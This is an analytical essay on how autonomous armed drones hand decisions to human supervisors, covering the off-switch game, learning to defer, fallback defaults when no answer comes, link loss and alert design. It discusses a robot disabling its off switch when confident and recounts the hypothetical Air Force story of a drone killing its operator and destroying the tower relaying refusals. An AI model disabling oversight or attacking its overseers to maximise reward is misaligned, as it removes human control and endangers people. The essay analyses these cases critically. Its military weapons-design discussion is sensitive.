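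The invented numbers below show how the robot's estimate changes the value of waiting. A person who always judges correctly allows every good action and blocks every bad one. The last column assumes a person who misjudges 10 per cent of actions.

| Robot's estimate of the action's value | Act immediately | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
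| Certainly +10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Asking a person helps only when the robot is uncertain whether an action is good, because the answer then provides information. In that case, asking is better than acting, even though the person sometimes errs. In the second row, it remains better until the person is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the robot is already certain, asking a fallible person makes the outcome worse.

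Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, a robot never loses by leaving its off switch enabled, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, any chance of a mistaken override makes disabling the switch the better option. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where deferring to the toddler would be foolish because the goal is clear and the toddler can't competently correct the driving.

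A drone that picks the option with the highest weighted total is in the first row of the table, because it treats that option as the one its commander wants, however narrow the lead. Asking a person can only reduce the total, since the person might choose a lower-scoring option, and waiting for the answer reduces it further.

Making the software uncertain about its objectives would give it a reason to consult a person, but too much uncertainty makes it useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that forcing it to defer more loses more value when it has many actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her. If it could find out another way, it might do best to disable its off switch, learn what she wants, and then decide.

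The model is also too optimistic about human error to suit a weapon, because it assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, whereas a supervisor on the convoy road has to make a very serious choice in a hurry. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic, and extends the result to any pattern of either. But both versions assume that the action has a definite value to the person, and in an irreconcilable conflict the supervisor may not have a settled preference for the software to learn.

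In drones, engineers can keep the handover to a person and the stop command outside the score, so that no total, however high, can outweigh them.

### The drone that attacked its operator

A story from 2023 made this problem famous, although the events in it never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. Its task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person giving the final approval. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After training penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower used to send the refusals.

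The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton corrected himself, saying that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Full Fact said it could find no further details of the thought experiment or where it came from.

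Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see it. The reasoning about points is sound, because a system that earns points only for destroyed targets gains nothing from obeying a refusal, and a penalty for one way of avoiding refusals leaves the others open. But the story doesn't explain how a drone that needed a person's approval to fire could fire at that person. The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own limits, and why its designers hadn't made attacks on friendly forces impossible. Without answers, the story illustrates a badly chosen reward but provides no evidence about how any real drone behaves.

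### Learning when to defer

Rather than write down the chance that a person will be right, engineers can have software learn it. In learning to defer, they train one model to label examples and another to decide which examples should go to a human expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the ideal rule, which is to defer whenever:

P(expert is right, given x) ≥ the highest probability the software should give any label for x

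Here x is the example, such as an image. If the software's best label for a vehicle has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the software should defer only if the expert is at least as likely to be right about that vehicle. A blurred image that the expert can't read any better may not be worth handing over.

The standard rule assumes that the expert always answers, and it doesn't penalize waiting. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds a small fixed penalty to each consultation in its experiments, but that penalty doesn't grow with the length of the wait, even if a truck is getting closer.

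The bigger obstacle is training data, because engineers need many examples with both the correct label and the expert's own answer. Human answers are expensive to collect, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) is one of several attempts to manage with fewer. Armed forces could collect them in exercises, but rare conflicts would supply few examples, and a supervisor's answers in a quiet simulator may be a poor guide to her answers under fire. An irreconcilable conflict has no correct label, so learning to defer could help decide who should identify the truck, but not who should decide between the convoy and the bus.

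People's accuracy can also change during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. Most methods treat the expert as equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues' method accounts for when in the session a case comes up and whether the expert's recent answers were right. In an image-labelling test with an expert whose accuracy dropped sharply, this raised the combined accuracy of the human and machine from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent. The experts in their main tests were simulated, but the gains were similar when the researchers replayed a few hundred answers from real annotators.

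The method can learn how well the supervisor is performing only from cases it has handed over and whose answers someone has checked. If it stops deferring to her when she is tired, it may not detect that she has recovered. In a war, checking whether she was right about a truck could take months or never happen.

Mou and colleagues also warn that when their method rates the expert as unreliable, the software takes over more cases, which reduces human oversight. That may be sensible for sorting images, but on the convoy road a tired supervisor would receive fewer alerts just as her monitoring was getting worse. She could easily take the drop in alerts as a sign that the drones were performing well.

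## What the system does if no answer comes

A supervisor may fail to answer because she is tired, busy with another drone, injured or out of contact. The drone still has to do something when the time budget runs out, and someone has to choose that fallback action before the mission.

### Consent and veto

If the operator doesn't answer, a system with a consent default holds its attack, as a human-in-the-loop weapon does, while one with a veto default goes ahead, as a human-on-the-loop weapon does. A commander can also combine the two defaults. The escort drone could use a veto default most of the time and switch to consent whenever it detects an irreconcilable conflict between its objectives.

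An invented example shows who bears the cost of silence. Suppose the supervisor fails to answer in 100 encounters between a military convoy and a truck with a bus beside it. In 30 of them, the truck carries a bomb that would kill 20 soldiers. In the other 70 it is harmless. Firing always stops the truck and always kills eight people on the bus. (For simplicity, the example leaves out the truck drivers and assumes that the bombs spare the bus.)

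| Default | 30 trucks with bombs | 70 harmless trucks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 600 soldiers die | Nobody dies | 600 |
| Veto | 240 bus passengers die | 560 bus passengers die | 800 |

Fewer people die under consent in this example, and the totals would be equal if 40 of the 100 trucks carried bombs. But people who disagree about how much risk soldiers should accept won't agree that the system should switch from consent to veto at 40. The dead under consent are all soldiers killed by an enemy, while the dead under veto are all civilians killed by the drone, most of them in strikes on trucks that carried no bombs.

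A veto default also treats any silence as permission. The drone fires whether the supervisor looked at the truck and agreed with the strike or never saw the alert.

Requiring a person's consent before the system acts helps when the machine is wrong and the person only doubts it. Jensen and Sharp, in their Lieber Institute post, recall a Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming missile strike, even though his computers rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false, and he may have averted a nuclear war by not reporting it. If a launch had followed automatically unless someone objected, his doubts would have helped only if he had objected in time.

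An enemy who can cut the link between a drone and its operator benefits whether the drone's default is to hold fire or to attack. A drone that needs the operator's consent can't stop him, and one that attacks unless the operator objects may go ahead without the only person who might have noticed a bus near the target.

Some manufacturers require a person's consent before the system attacks. *DSEI 2025* (Reardon, 2025) describes the Blaze, a Latvian interceptor that takes off and finds its target by itself, then waits for a person to confirm the target visually. If its link breaks, it destroys itself, according to *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN about Business Insider's reporting. Both descriptions come from the manufacturer. If they are right, a broken link ends the interception and leaves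 whoever the incoming drone was going to hit in danger.

### Fallback actions

A drone that doesn't attack can still do several other things, and each is safe only for a while.

| Fallback action | What it gains | When it stops being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Spares the bus and leaves the choice open | The truck gets close enough to harm the convoy |
| Keep watching | May show whether the truck is a threat | The answer would come too late to use, or the drone runs low on power |
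| Move away | Adds distance, and perhaps time | The drone loses sight of the truck or can no longer reach it |
| Warn | Gives an innocent driver the chance to stop | The driver can't see or understand the warning, or an attacker speeds up |
| Withdraw | Takes the weapon away from the civilians | The convoy has no other protection |
| Deactivate | Prevents any later mistaken attack | The drone could fall on people, or the convoy still needs it |

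The drone should usually take whichever of these actions it can undo first, with a deadline for each. On the convoy road it could hold fire and keep watching while it warned the driver, and still attack if the supervisor answered at the last moment. Once it has flown home or shut itself down, it can no longer act on her answer. If warning the driver is pointless once the truck is within 100 metres, the drone needs to start well before then.

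Jensen and Sharp think any responsible commander wants to be able, at the least, to turn a weapon off. That is surely right for a malfunctioning weapon. But that doesn't mean a weapon should turn itself off whenever nobody answers, since the silence may have a cause unrelated to the weapon, and the people it protects may be under fire.

### Holding fire under attack

If gunmen are already shooting at the aid workers, a drone that holds fire leaves the convoy in danger. Holding fire may still be the right choice, for instance if the gunmen are firing from a crowded school, but the commander should make that choice knowing that doing nothing can also lead to harm.

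Missile defence is the hardest case for a consent default, under which the system holds fire unless a human approves. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile, and several may arrive together. Suppose eight missiles will hit within 30 seconds, and a sailor needs five seconds to approve each shot. She can approve only six, so two missiles get through even if she makes no mistakes.

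The Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It waives that review for supervised systems that defend bases, or crewed vehicles and ships, against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one at a time. The waiver also covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. In those cases, holding fire would mean losing equipment rather than lives, so the case for treating an operator's silence as permission is much weaker.

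Firing by default is easier to justify against an incoming missile because nobody is inside it, but only if the system has identified it correctly. The department limits its exception to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, but equipment includes crewed aircraft such as the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. Requiring consent for every shot didn't work well either, since by Hawley's account it effectively took Patriot out of combat.

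A compromise would allow firing by default only inside the safe-fire zones that air defence systems already derive from flight paths, and require consent everywhere else. This requires up-to-date flight information, which the Patriot crews often lacked. It would also do little for the convoy, because a public road has no such zones.

### When the link fails

Losing the link is different from having a slow supervisor, because the drone can't receive a veto even if the supervisor sends one in time. Under US policy, what a weapon may do after losing its link depends mainly on whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets.

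The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If its link fails, it can finish attacking the target its operator selected, but it can't look for another. The operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but selecting a type of tank doesn't count. A drone that lost its link and then attacked any tank it found would therefore be acting as an autonomous weapon.

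An autonomous weapon may select and attack targets that no person picked out, and the policy section of the 2023 directive has no separate rule for what such a weapon must do when communication fails. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that these weapons matter most where forces can't rely on their communications. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that this means broad human involvement in how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. On that reading, people can exercise their judgment before launch, and it still counts if the link is later lost.

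The written definitions are stricter for supervised weapons. The department defines them as designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails, and it counts degraded communications as a kind of failure. These definitions seem to mean that a supervised weapon shouldn't keep attacking after it loses its only link, unless someone has another way to stop it. This isn't explicit in the directive, though, and a developer could call the same drone autonomous without claiming that anyone supervises it.

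An authorisation that expires is a more practical safeguard. The directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to terminate the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost its link can only terminate. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on a two-kilometre stretch of road for 20 minutes. A drone that loses contact in the first minute may keep operating for another 19, but it can't attack two hours later, or in the next village, under the same order.

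The limits are hard to choose. A short authorisation may run out during an ambush, when nobody can renew it, and an enemy who knows the limit can wait for it to pass. A long one leaves more time for conditions on the road to change. An area limit also depends on the drone being able to determine its position. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, the drone maker KrattWorks says its drone can respond to losing satellite navigation by returning home or by flying on until the signal comes back. An armed drone that flies on without a reliable position may leave the authorised area without detecting that it has, so losing a reliable position should probably end the authorisation too.

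### Finishing the attack without a pilot

The main public evidence of what armed drones do after losing their links comes from reports on the war in Ukraine, because links fail so often there. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider, according to UNIAN, that many drones have a "target lock", which lets them complete an attack on a target a person has chosen if contact then fails. He finds this very useful because operators frequently lose the signal before impact. He also said that all the systems now on the battlefield keep a person in the loop to a considerable extent.

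Under this arrangement, a person has to approve the target, but nobody can withdraw that approval once the link breaks. The operator's control may already be limited before then. Ukraine's defence ministry says that in the last phase of an attack by the LITAVR drone, the operator controls only the drone's speed.

Zhluktenko's account is good evidence that soldiers use target lock, although he serves in the force that uses it and gave no figures for how well it works. Much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell the technology. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law advertises an add-on that can complete an attack after the drone loses its link. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of New York Times reporting, attributes the same ability to add-ons from NORDA Dynamics and to the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by former Google head Eric Schmidt. CSIS's *Ukraine’s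 Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* confirms that Ukrainian industry is developing such software for many kinds of drone. None of this evidence shows how often a drone hits the vehicle its operator chose rather than a similar one nearby.

Videos don't settle the question either. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability* called the claims about two early clips "a bit overblown". It judged that the clips showed an autopilot holding the drone's course after the link degraded, perhaps with some automatic guidance as well. An autopilot can hold a course without recognising the target.

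Ukraine says its June 2025 attack on Russian airfields hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukrainian officials, some of the drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes and set off their warheads automatically when they detected targets. If the officials are right, people had chosen the routes, but it is unclear whether anyone had chosen each aircraft. The Institute for the Study of War, quoted by *Business Insider*, judged at the time that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

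Two reports from 2026 describe drones that chose their final targets with no person able to intervene. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten Ukrainian drones cut their own link near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the claim.

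The evidence is better for a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first such deaths that Ukraine has documented. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the findings of the Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras and small computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. The specialists believe an operator sent the drone towards a place such as a petrol station and the drone then picked out a target there, such as a propane tank.

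The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could have called off the attack, but weaker evidence that the drone selected its own target, because a drone flying to a fixed point wouldn't need an antenna either. The main evidence that it selected its own target is its code, which the specialists say showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article didn't show the one that killed the three people. All the experts were Ukrainian, and nobody independent appears to have published a check of the code.

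These drones had no control link, so they didn't need a fallback action for losing one. They are still unusual. Meduza reports that, until now, both sides have used machine vision at scale only after an operator has chosen the target. But Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. This seems at odds with Ukraine's official position. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's position is that it doesn't field such weapons and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception.

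### Civilians who arrive after the last decision

Suppose the supervisor approves an attack on the truck while the road looks empty, the link fails, and the bus pulls up beside the truck ten seconds later. The drone is still attacking the target she chose, but nobody has approved an attack on the truck with a bus next to it.

The Department of Defense counts an attack as an "unintended engagement" if it harms civilians more than the law and the commander's intent allow, even if the weapon hits the right target. Before development, its reviewers must also verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and things that aren't targets. Target lock may not account for these risks, because software that follows a truck accurately may be unable to detect that a bus has arrived nearby.

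This matters more the older the supervisor's decision is. If vehicles pass the spot at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). That is about 5 per cent for a drone that strikes 30 seconds after the decision and about 86 per cent for one that strikes 20 minutes after. An authorisation that expires therefore protects civilians better when it is short, and protects them much less on a busy road than on an empty one.

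Defenders of target lock can reply that armies already use weapons they cannot call back after firing. A bus may also drive up to the target while an artillery shell is in the air, and few people conclude that armies must give up artillery. The comparison is fair for a drone that loses contact a few seconds before impact, but poor for one that keeps flying for many minutes. Unlike a shell, the drone also has a camera, so it may be able to check the target again before it strikes.

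Engineers could have the drone compare the scene with the one the supervisor approved and break off if a person or vehicle has appeared. They would have to accept more failed attacks, some of them because an enemy has learned to stay close to civilians. The check would also miss people the camera can't see. The last useful check has to come while the drone can still reach empty ground, because turning away close to the target may only move the explosion a short distance.

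It may be hard to find out afterwards whether any of this worked. A drone without a link sends back no video and leaves little in the operator's records, according to Small Wars Journal. If it destroys itself on impact, investigators may never learn whether the bus was there when the drone began its dive.

### Several handovers at once

One event can cause conflicts between objectives in several drones at once. In the earlier forty-second example, the machine's own steps left the supervisor 32 seconds to respond, and she needed 26. If all six of her drones detect the same truck and each raises a separate alert, she can answer only one in time. The other five take the default action, so in an ambush the default effectively determines what most of the drones do.

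Software can combine the alerts into a single question about the truck, so that her one answer covers all six drones and still arrives in time. This stops working if the drones face different choices, for example because three trucks are approaching from different directions. If she spends 18 seconds noticing the alert and understanding the whole scene, she has 14 seconds left, which is enough for one eight-second decision but not two.

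Combining alerts also spreads mistakes. Six drones running the same software may all misidentify the truck in the same way, and the supervisor could easily mistake six matching reports for strong confirmation. If she wrongly approves the attack, her approval reaches every drone at once.

The drones' fallback actions also need to be coordinated. If all six drones fire by default, the bus is beside six explosions instead of one. If all six keep watching the truck, none of them covers the rest of the road. Planners could assign one drone to deal with the truck while the others hold fire and spread out. They also have to decide which alert the supervisor sees first. Sorting by deadline favours whoever faces the fastest threat, while sorting by expected harm brings back the dispute over how to weigh soldiers against civilians.

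A second supervisor would help more than better sorting, but armies often want autonomy because they are short of people. UNIAN reports that Ukraine hopes autonomy will let one person run many systems, and Newser describes a Ukrainian product, Pasika, that lets a single operator manage dozens of drones. One supervisor may be able to manage 30 drones on planned routes, but if an ambush brought all 30 into conflict, her 32 seconds would give her about one second for each. A commander who wants a person to make those decisions has to limit the number of drones to what she can handle in the worst minute of the mission, which may cancel most of the savings in staff.

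## What the operator must be told at handover

Suppose the link works and the supervisor is free when the drone's alert reaches her. In the 40-second example, she has 32 seconds to send a command and needs about 26 of them. She spends most of those 26 seconds working out what is happening, so the alert's content and layout can determine whether she makes a real decision or just presses a button.

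Once she accepts the alert, she becomes the operator for that decision. The handover has six steps, and each can fail in a way that shows up in the system's records.

| Step | Main design choices | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Sound, vibration or light, and how much it differs from routine alerts | Nobody reacts within a few seconds |
| Acknowledgement | What pressing the button commits her to, and who gets the alert next if she doesn't press it | She accepts before she could have read anything, or accepts and then does nothing |
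| Picture of the situation | How much detail to show, and in what order | She searches other screens for facts the message should have contained |
| Choice | Which options to list, and whether to recommend one | She takes the top option in every case, or runs out of time |
| Command | Which controls to use, and how long a command stays valid | The drone receives a command she didn't intend |
| Confirmation | What the drone reports back | Her display shows "sent", but the drone never reports acting |

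### Alert and acknowledgement

Much of the evidence on alerts comes from self-driving cars that require the driver to take over when they meet something they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes. In studies that compared alerts directly, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual alert. Only a handful of studies made each comparison, but the result is plausible, especially for someone watching several video feeds. Those 1.4 seconds would be nearly half of the three seconds the example allows for noticing the alert.

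Alerts that indicated where the hazard was didn't make drivers respond faster, but Zhang and colleagues think they might still help drivers respond well. A supervisor of six drones needs to know at least which one sent the alert.

Acknowledging the alert should mean only "I have this one". If the same button also approves an attack, an operator could approve one while trying to silence an alarm. Both sides also need to know who is in charge after she presses the button. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes a model by Joseph Lyons in which the person and the robot need a shared understanding of who is responsible for each task. Without one, the operator may think the drone is still handling the truck while the drone waits for her.

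If she doesn't acknowledge the alert, the system can pass it to a second supervisor, but it has to do so quickly. If it waits five seconds, he has 27 seconds left and needs 26, assuming he works at the same speed. After a ten-second wait, he would have only 22 seconds, which isn't enough.

### Why drivers' times are a weak guide

The mean takeover time across Zhang and colleagues' studies was 2.72 seconds, measured up to the moment the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. That figure doesn't show that 26 seconds was ample in the convoy case. A driver can often brake first and work out the rest afterwards, but the drone's operator has no equivalent first move, because both firing and holding fire may kill people. Even drivers, in some of the studies, reacted quickly but hazardously, such as by braking severely, when they had little time or a heavy mental workload.

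A driver who looks up sees the road directly, while the supervisor sees it through a camera, perhaps just after looking at a different road through another drone. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts what drivers do while the car drives itself by whether it involves vision, hearing, movement or thought. Checking on another drone involves at least vision and thought. In Zhang and colleagues' direct comparisons, the side task that caused the largest delay was holding a device, which added about 1.3 seconds.

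Almost all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less at risk and usually face several takeovers in one session. Drivers responded about a second faster on their second takeover. A supervisor may go months without a real conflict between a drone's objectives, so her first response matters most.

Averages can also hide failures. Suppose supervisors answer 95 of 100 alerts in 20 seconds and the other five in 60. The mean is 22 seconds, within the 32 available, yet five answers arrive too late. If those five alerts go unanswered and researchers leave them out, the mean falls to 20 seconds and the system looks better. Zhang and colleagues warn that the reported means in their data left out drivers who didn't react.

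The driving research is more useful for showing what affects how quickly people take over. Drivers take longer when they have more time. Mean takeover times were 2.25 seconds when urgency was high and 3.95 seconds when it was low, and in one experiment with a 60-second countdown drivers took almost 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues think drivers use the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into position, so they argue that engineers shouldn't necessarily aim for fast takeovers and should try to give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors. The same is probably true for drones. If the convoy slows down, the operator may answer later, but that isn't a failure if she uses the time to look at the truck.

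Earlier reviews of the driving research suggested that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver to take over and that ten seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish a safe time budget for cars, and it certainly can't do so for decisions about force.

### What the message should contain

An adult reads roughly four words a second, so 15 seconds is enough for about 60 words and no video. The message has to be short, but the operator needs to know which goals conflict, what the drone has detected and how sure it is, what it can't see, what each option may cost, how long she has, and what will happen if she doesn't answer. For the original convoy of aid workers and a few soldiers, with the side street blocked, it could look like this (the numbers are again invented):

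> **Drone 3: decide within 32 seconds**
>
> Truck nearing convoy, bus beside it
>
> **Conflict:** firing endangers bus, holding endangers convoy
>
> **Seen:** covered truck, not slowing. Bomb: 30% (10–50%)
>
> **Not seen:** truck's load, bus passengers
>
> **Fire:** about 8 die on bus (3–15), plus driver
>
> **Hold:** if bomb, about 3 die on bus, 12 in convoy; if not, none
>
> **No answer:** hold, keep watching

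A poor version is shorter and looks more decisive:

> **OBJECTIVE CONFLICT, PRIORITY 1**
>
> Target: truck. Confidence: 94%
>
> Recommended: ENGAGE
>
> **Accept / Cancel**

The poor version leaves out the bus, which is the reason for asking her. The 94 per cent is the software's confidence that the vehicle is a truck, but an operator in a hurry could easily read it as the chance that the truck is a threat. "Cancel" might mean "don't fire" or "close this message". She also can't tell how long she has or what the drone will do if she hesitates.

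The good version gives the time left to send a command. The truck is 34 seconds away when the message appears, and a command takes two seconds to reach the drone and take effect, so the operator has 32 seconds to send one. A countdown to the truck's arrival would encourage her to answer in the last two seconds, when a command would take effect too late.

The good version also lists the possible outcomes of holding fire separately. Either the truck is harmless and nobody dies, or it carries a bomb and about 15 people die. Averaging these would give about 4.5 deaths, a result nobody expects. An operator who knows something about the truck, perhaps because a local police officer has just called about a missing delivery, can use the two figures but not the average.

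The line on what the drone can't see may be the most important if the missing information is about people. Without it, the operator might read "about 8" as a count of passengers the drone has seen, rather than an estimate for a typical bus. Some details still have to be left out, so the sample omits the 2 per cent chance that a bomb would reach the convoy even after the drone fired, which is unlikely to change her decision.

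The scene may change while the operator reads the message. Constantly changing numbers would be hard to follow, so the display could keep the text still and mark any line that is no longer true. If the bus pulls away, the display should replace the message, because the conflict it describes no longer exists.

### Situation awareness and transparency

The psychologist Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness explains why a list of correct facts may not be enough. As Bhaskara summarises it, a person first perceives the relevant things around her, then understands what they mean for her goals, and then predicts what will happen next. On the convoy road, the operator perceives a truck and a bus, understands that an attack on the truck would hit the bus, and predicts that the truck will reach the convoy in about half a minute. If she saw both vehicles on the screen but misjudged how close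 together they were, she would succeed at the first level but fail at the second.

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues adapted Endsley's levels to describe what a machine's display should provide. They called the result the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. An "agent" here is software that can plan or act with some independence, and "transparency" is how well a person can understand it.

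| Level | What the person needs (Endsley) | What the display provides (Chen and colleagues) | In the convoy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To perceive what is there | The agent's goals, current state and proposed actions | The truck, the bus and the drone's default |
| 2 | To understand what it means | The agent's reasoning, including constraints and trade-offs | Why firing and holding conflict |
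| 3 | To predict what comes next | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | Deaths under each option, and the time left |

Chen and colleagues don't think every display needs all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough. This makes sense for a routine choice of route, but the second level is hard to drop from a handover because it covers the trade-off the operator has to decide.

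Lyons's model includes how the machine senses its surroundings. In his example, a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors to locate emergencies. Someone who knows this will doubt the robot if the ground sensors become unreliable. The drone's operator could likewise discount the bomb estimate if she knew it came mainly from an informant she distrusted.

### Experiments on showing more

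Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested whether transparency helps people who direct several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent suggested a preferred plan and an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only the basic plans. The next added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and suitability, and the highest added uncertainties, such as how fog might affect speed.

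The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions, because it didn't account for outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. This is a good feature of the experiment, because one of the best reasons to ask a person is that they have information the machine lacks.

According to Bhaskara, participants correctly accepted the agent's first choice 87 per cent of the time when they could see its reasons, 11 percentage points more than with the basic plans. Also showing uncertainty raised this only to 89 per cent, which wasn't a statistically reliable improvement. Mercado and colleagues found that performance and trust rose with transparency, while response times and workload didn't. This suggests that giving the operator a few well-chosen reasons at handover may not slow them down.

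Bhaskara later reviewed five studies, including Mercado's, and found that giving the agent's reasons generally helped, but adding more information sometimes made performance worse. In one of the five, participants guided a simulated convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Giving a reason such as "dense fog" helped a little, but adding the report's age appeared to make the advice more ambiguous, probably because participants had to work out whether an hour-old report still mattered. A handover message should therefore explain what old data implies, such as "bus may have moved", rather than only give its age.

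Uncertainty is especially awkward to display. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness. In that study, showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. However, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that people performed better when an interface showed uncertainty, even though they seemed to find it less usable. So an operator's complaint that a display is cluttered isn't enough reason to remove its warnings.

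More worryingly, explanations can make people agree with a machine even when it is wrong. In an experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles on 200 missions each, with at most 25 seconds per mission. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. When it showed more of how it reached its recommendation, the students accepted good advice more often and decided faster, but they were no better at rejecting bad advice. The same article cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

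The 2024 experiment also tested whether the software should show how confident it is. Half the students saw a label saying it was "highly" confident (90 per cent) or "somewhat" confident (60 per cent). When the label said "somewhat", they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and they did no better overall than students who saw no label. Rejecting all the "somewhat" confident advice would have been a mistake, because it was still right more often than wrong. In an older study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so distrusting it was sensible. A label such as "low confidence" is therefore of little use unless the operator knows how often such advice is wrong.

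Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, that letting operators choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. With a fixed format, the operator also doesn't have to spend any of her 32 seconds at handover adjusting what she sees.

These experiments are closer to drone supervision than the driving studies are, but most still make the task easier than it would be in war. The students in the 2024 experiment had one task at a time and learned after every mission whether they had been right. Studies with professionals, including ships' navigators and nuclear plant operators, have generally found benefits from transparency too. Van de Merwe's *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* found that transparency affected situation awareness and performance with an autonomous collision-avoidance system, but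 not mental workload. But these tasks usually have a correct answer, and no experiment described here asked people to choose between two groups who might die.

### Whether the machine should recommend an option

A recommendation saves time, and good software may estimate blast damage or a truck's speed much better than a person can. Tatasciore and Loft warn in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* that time pressure can increase people's workload and make them use decision aids less accurately. It might seem perverse to withhold the software's recommendation from an operator with eight seconds to decide.

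But in an irreconcilable conflict, the machine has no best answer to withhold. It could recommend holding fire on the convoy road by comparing expected deaths, about 9 if it fires and 4.5 if it holds. This counts every life equally, including those of soldiers and a driver who may be a bomber. If deaths in the convoy count more than 2.25 times as much as the others, firing becomes the better choice. A recommendation would therefore apply a ranking that nobody has approved, and the experiments suggest that adding a convincing explanation would make the operator more likely to accept it.

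The machine should still give the operator factual advice. It could recommend looking at the truck from the east, where its cover is loose, or report that a warning shot would come too late. But it shouldn't recommend whether to risk the bus or the convoy.

Cowen and Williams suggest a stronger way to keep people from simply accepting a machine's answer. They want displays to set out the steps of a decision and make the user question them, for instance by trying out "what if" cases. This is a good idea for a commander planning a strike an hour ahead, but an operator with eight seconds could answer at most one question, such as "Is there anything the drone doesn't know?"

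Even without the word "recommended", a display could push the operator toward one option, for example with a large red button marked "Fire" or a list that always begins with the same option. The designers could give both options the same size and level of detail, and use exercises to check whether swapping their order changes what people choose. In service, though, each control should stay in the same place, because moving it could cause a different and worse mistake.

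### Command and confirmation

A command should describe its effect. "Fire at truck" and "Hold fire" are much harder to confuse than "Accept" and "Cancel", and the Patriot order to bring launchers "to ready" showed how badly a vague command can go wrong. Holding fire should take one press, while firing can reasonably take two separate actions, though the second uses part of the time budget.

The command should also apply only to the scene the operator saw. The earlier check for new arrivals still applies, but if the link is working, the drone can request another decision from her instead of breaking off. Minor changes can't be allowed to cancel the command, because on a busy road they would cancel it constantly. Planners therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as a new situation.

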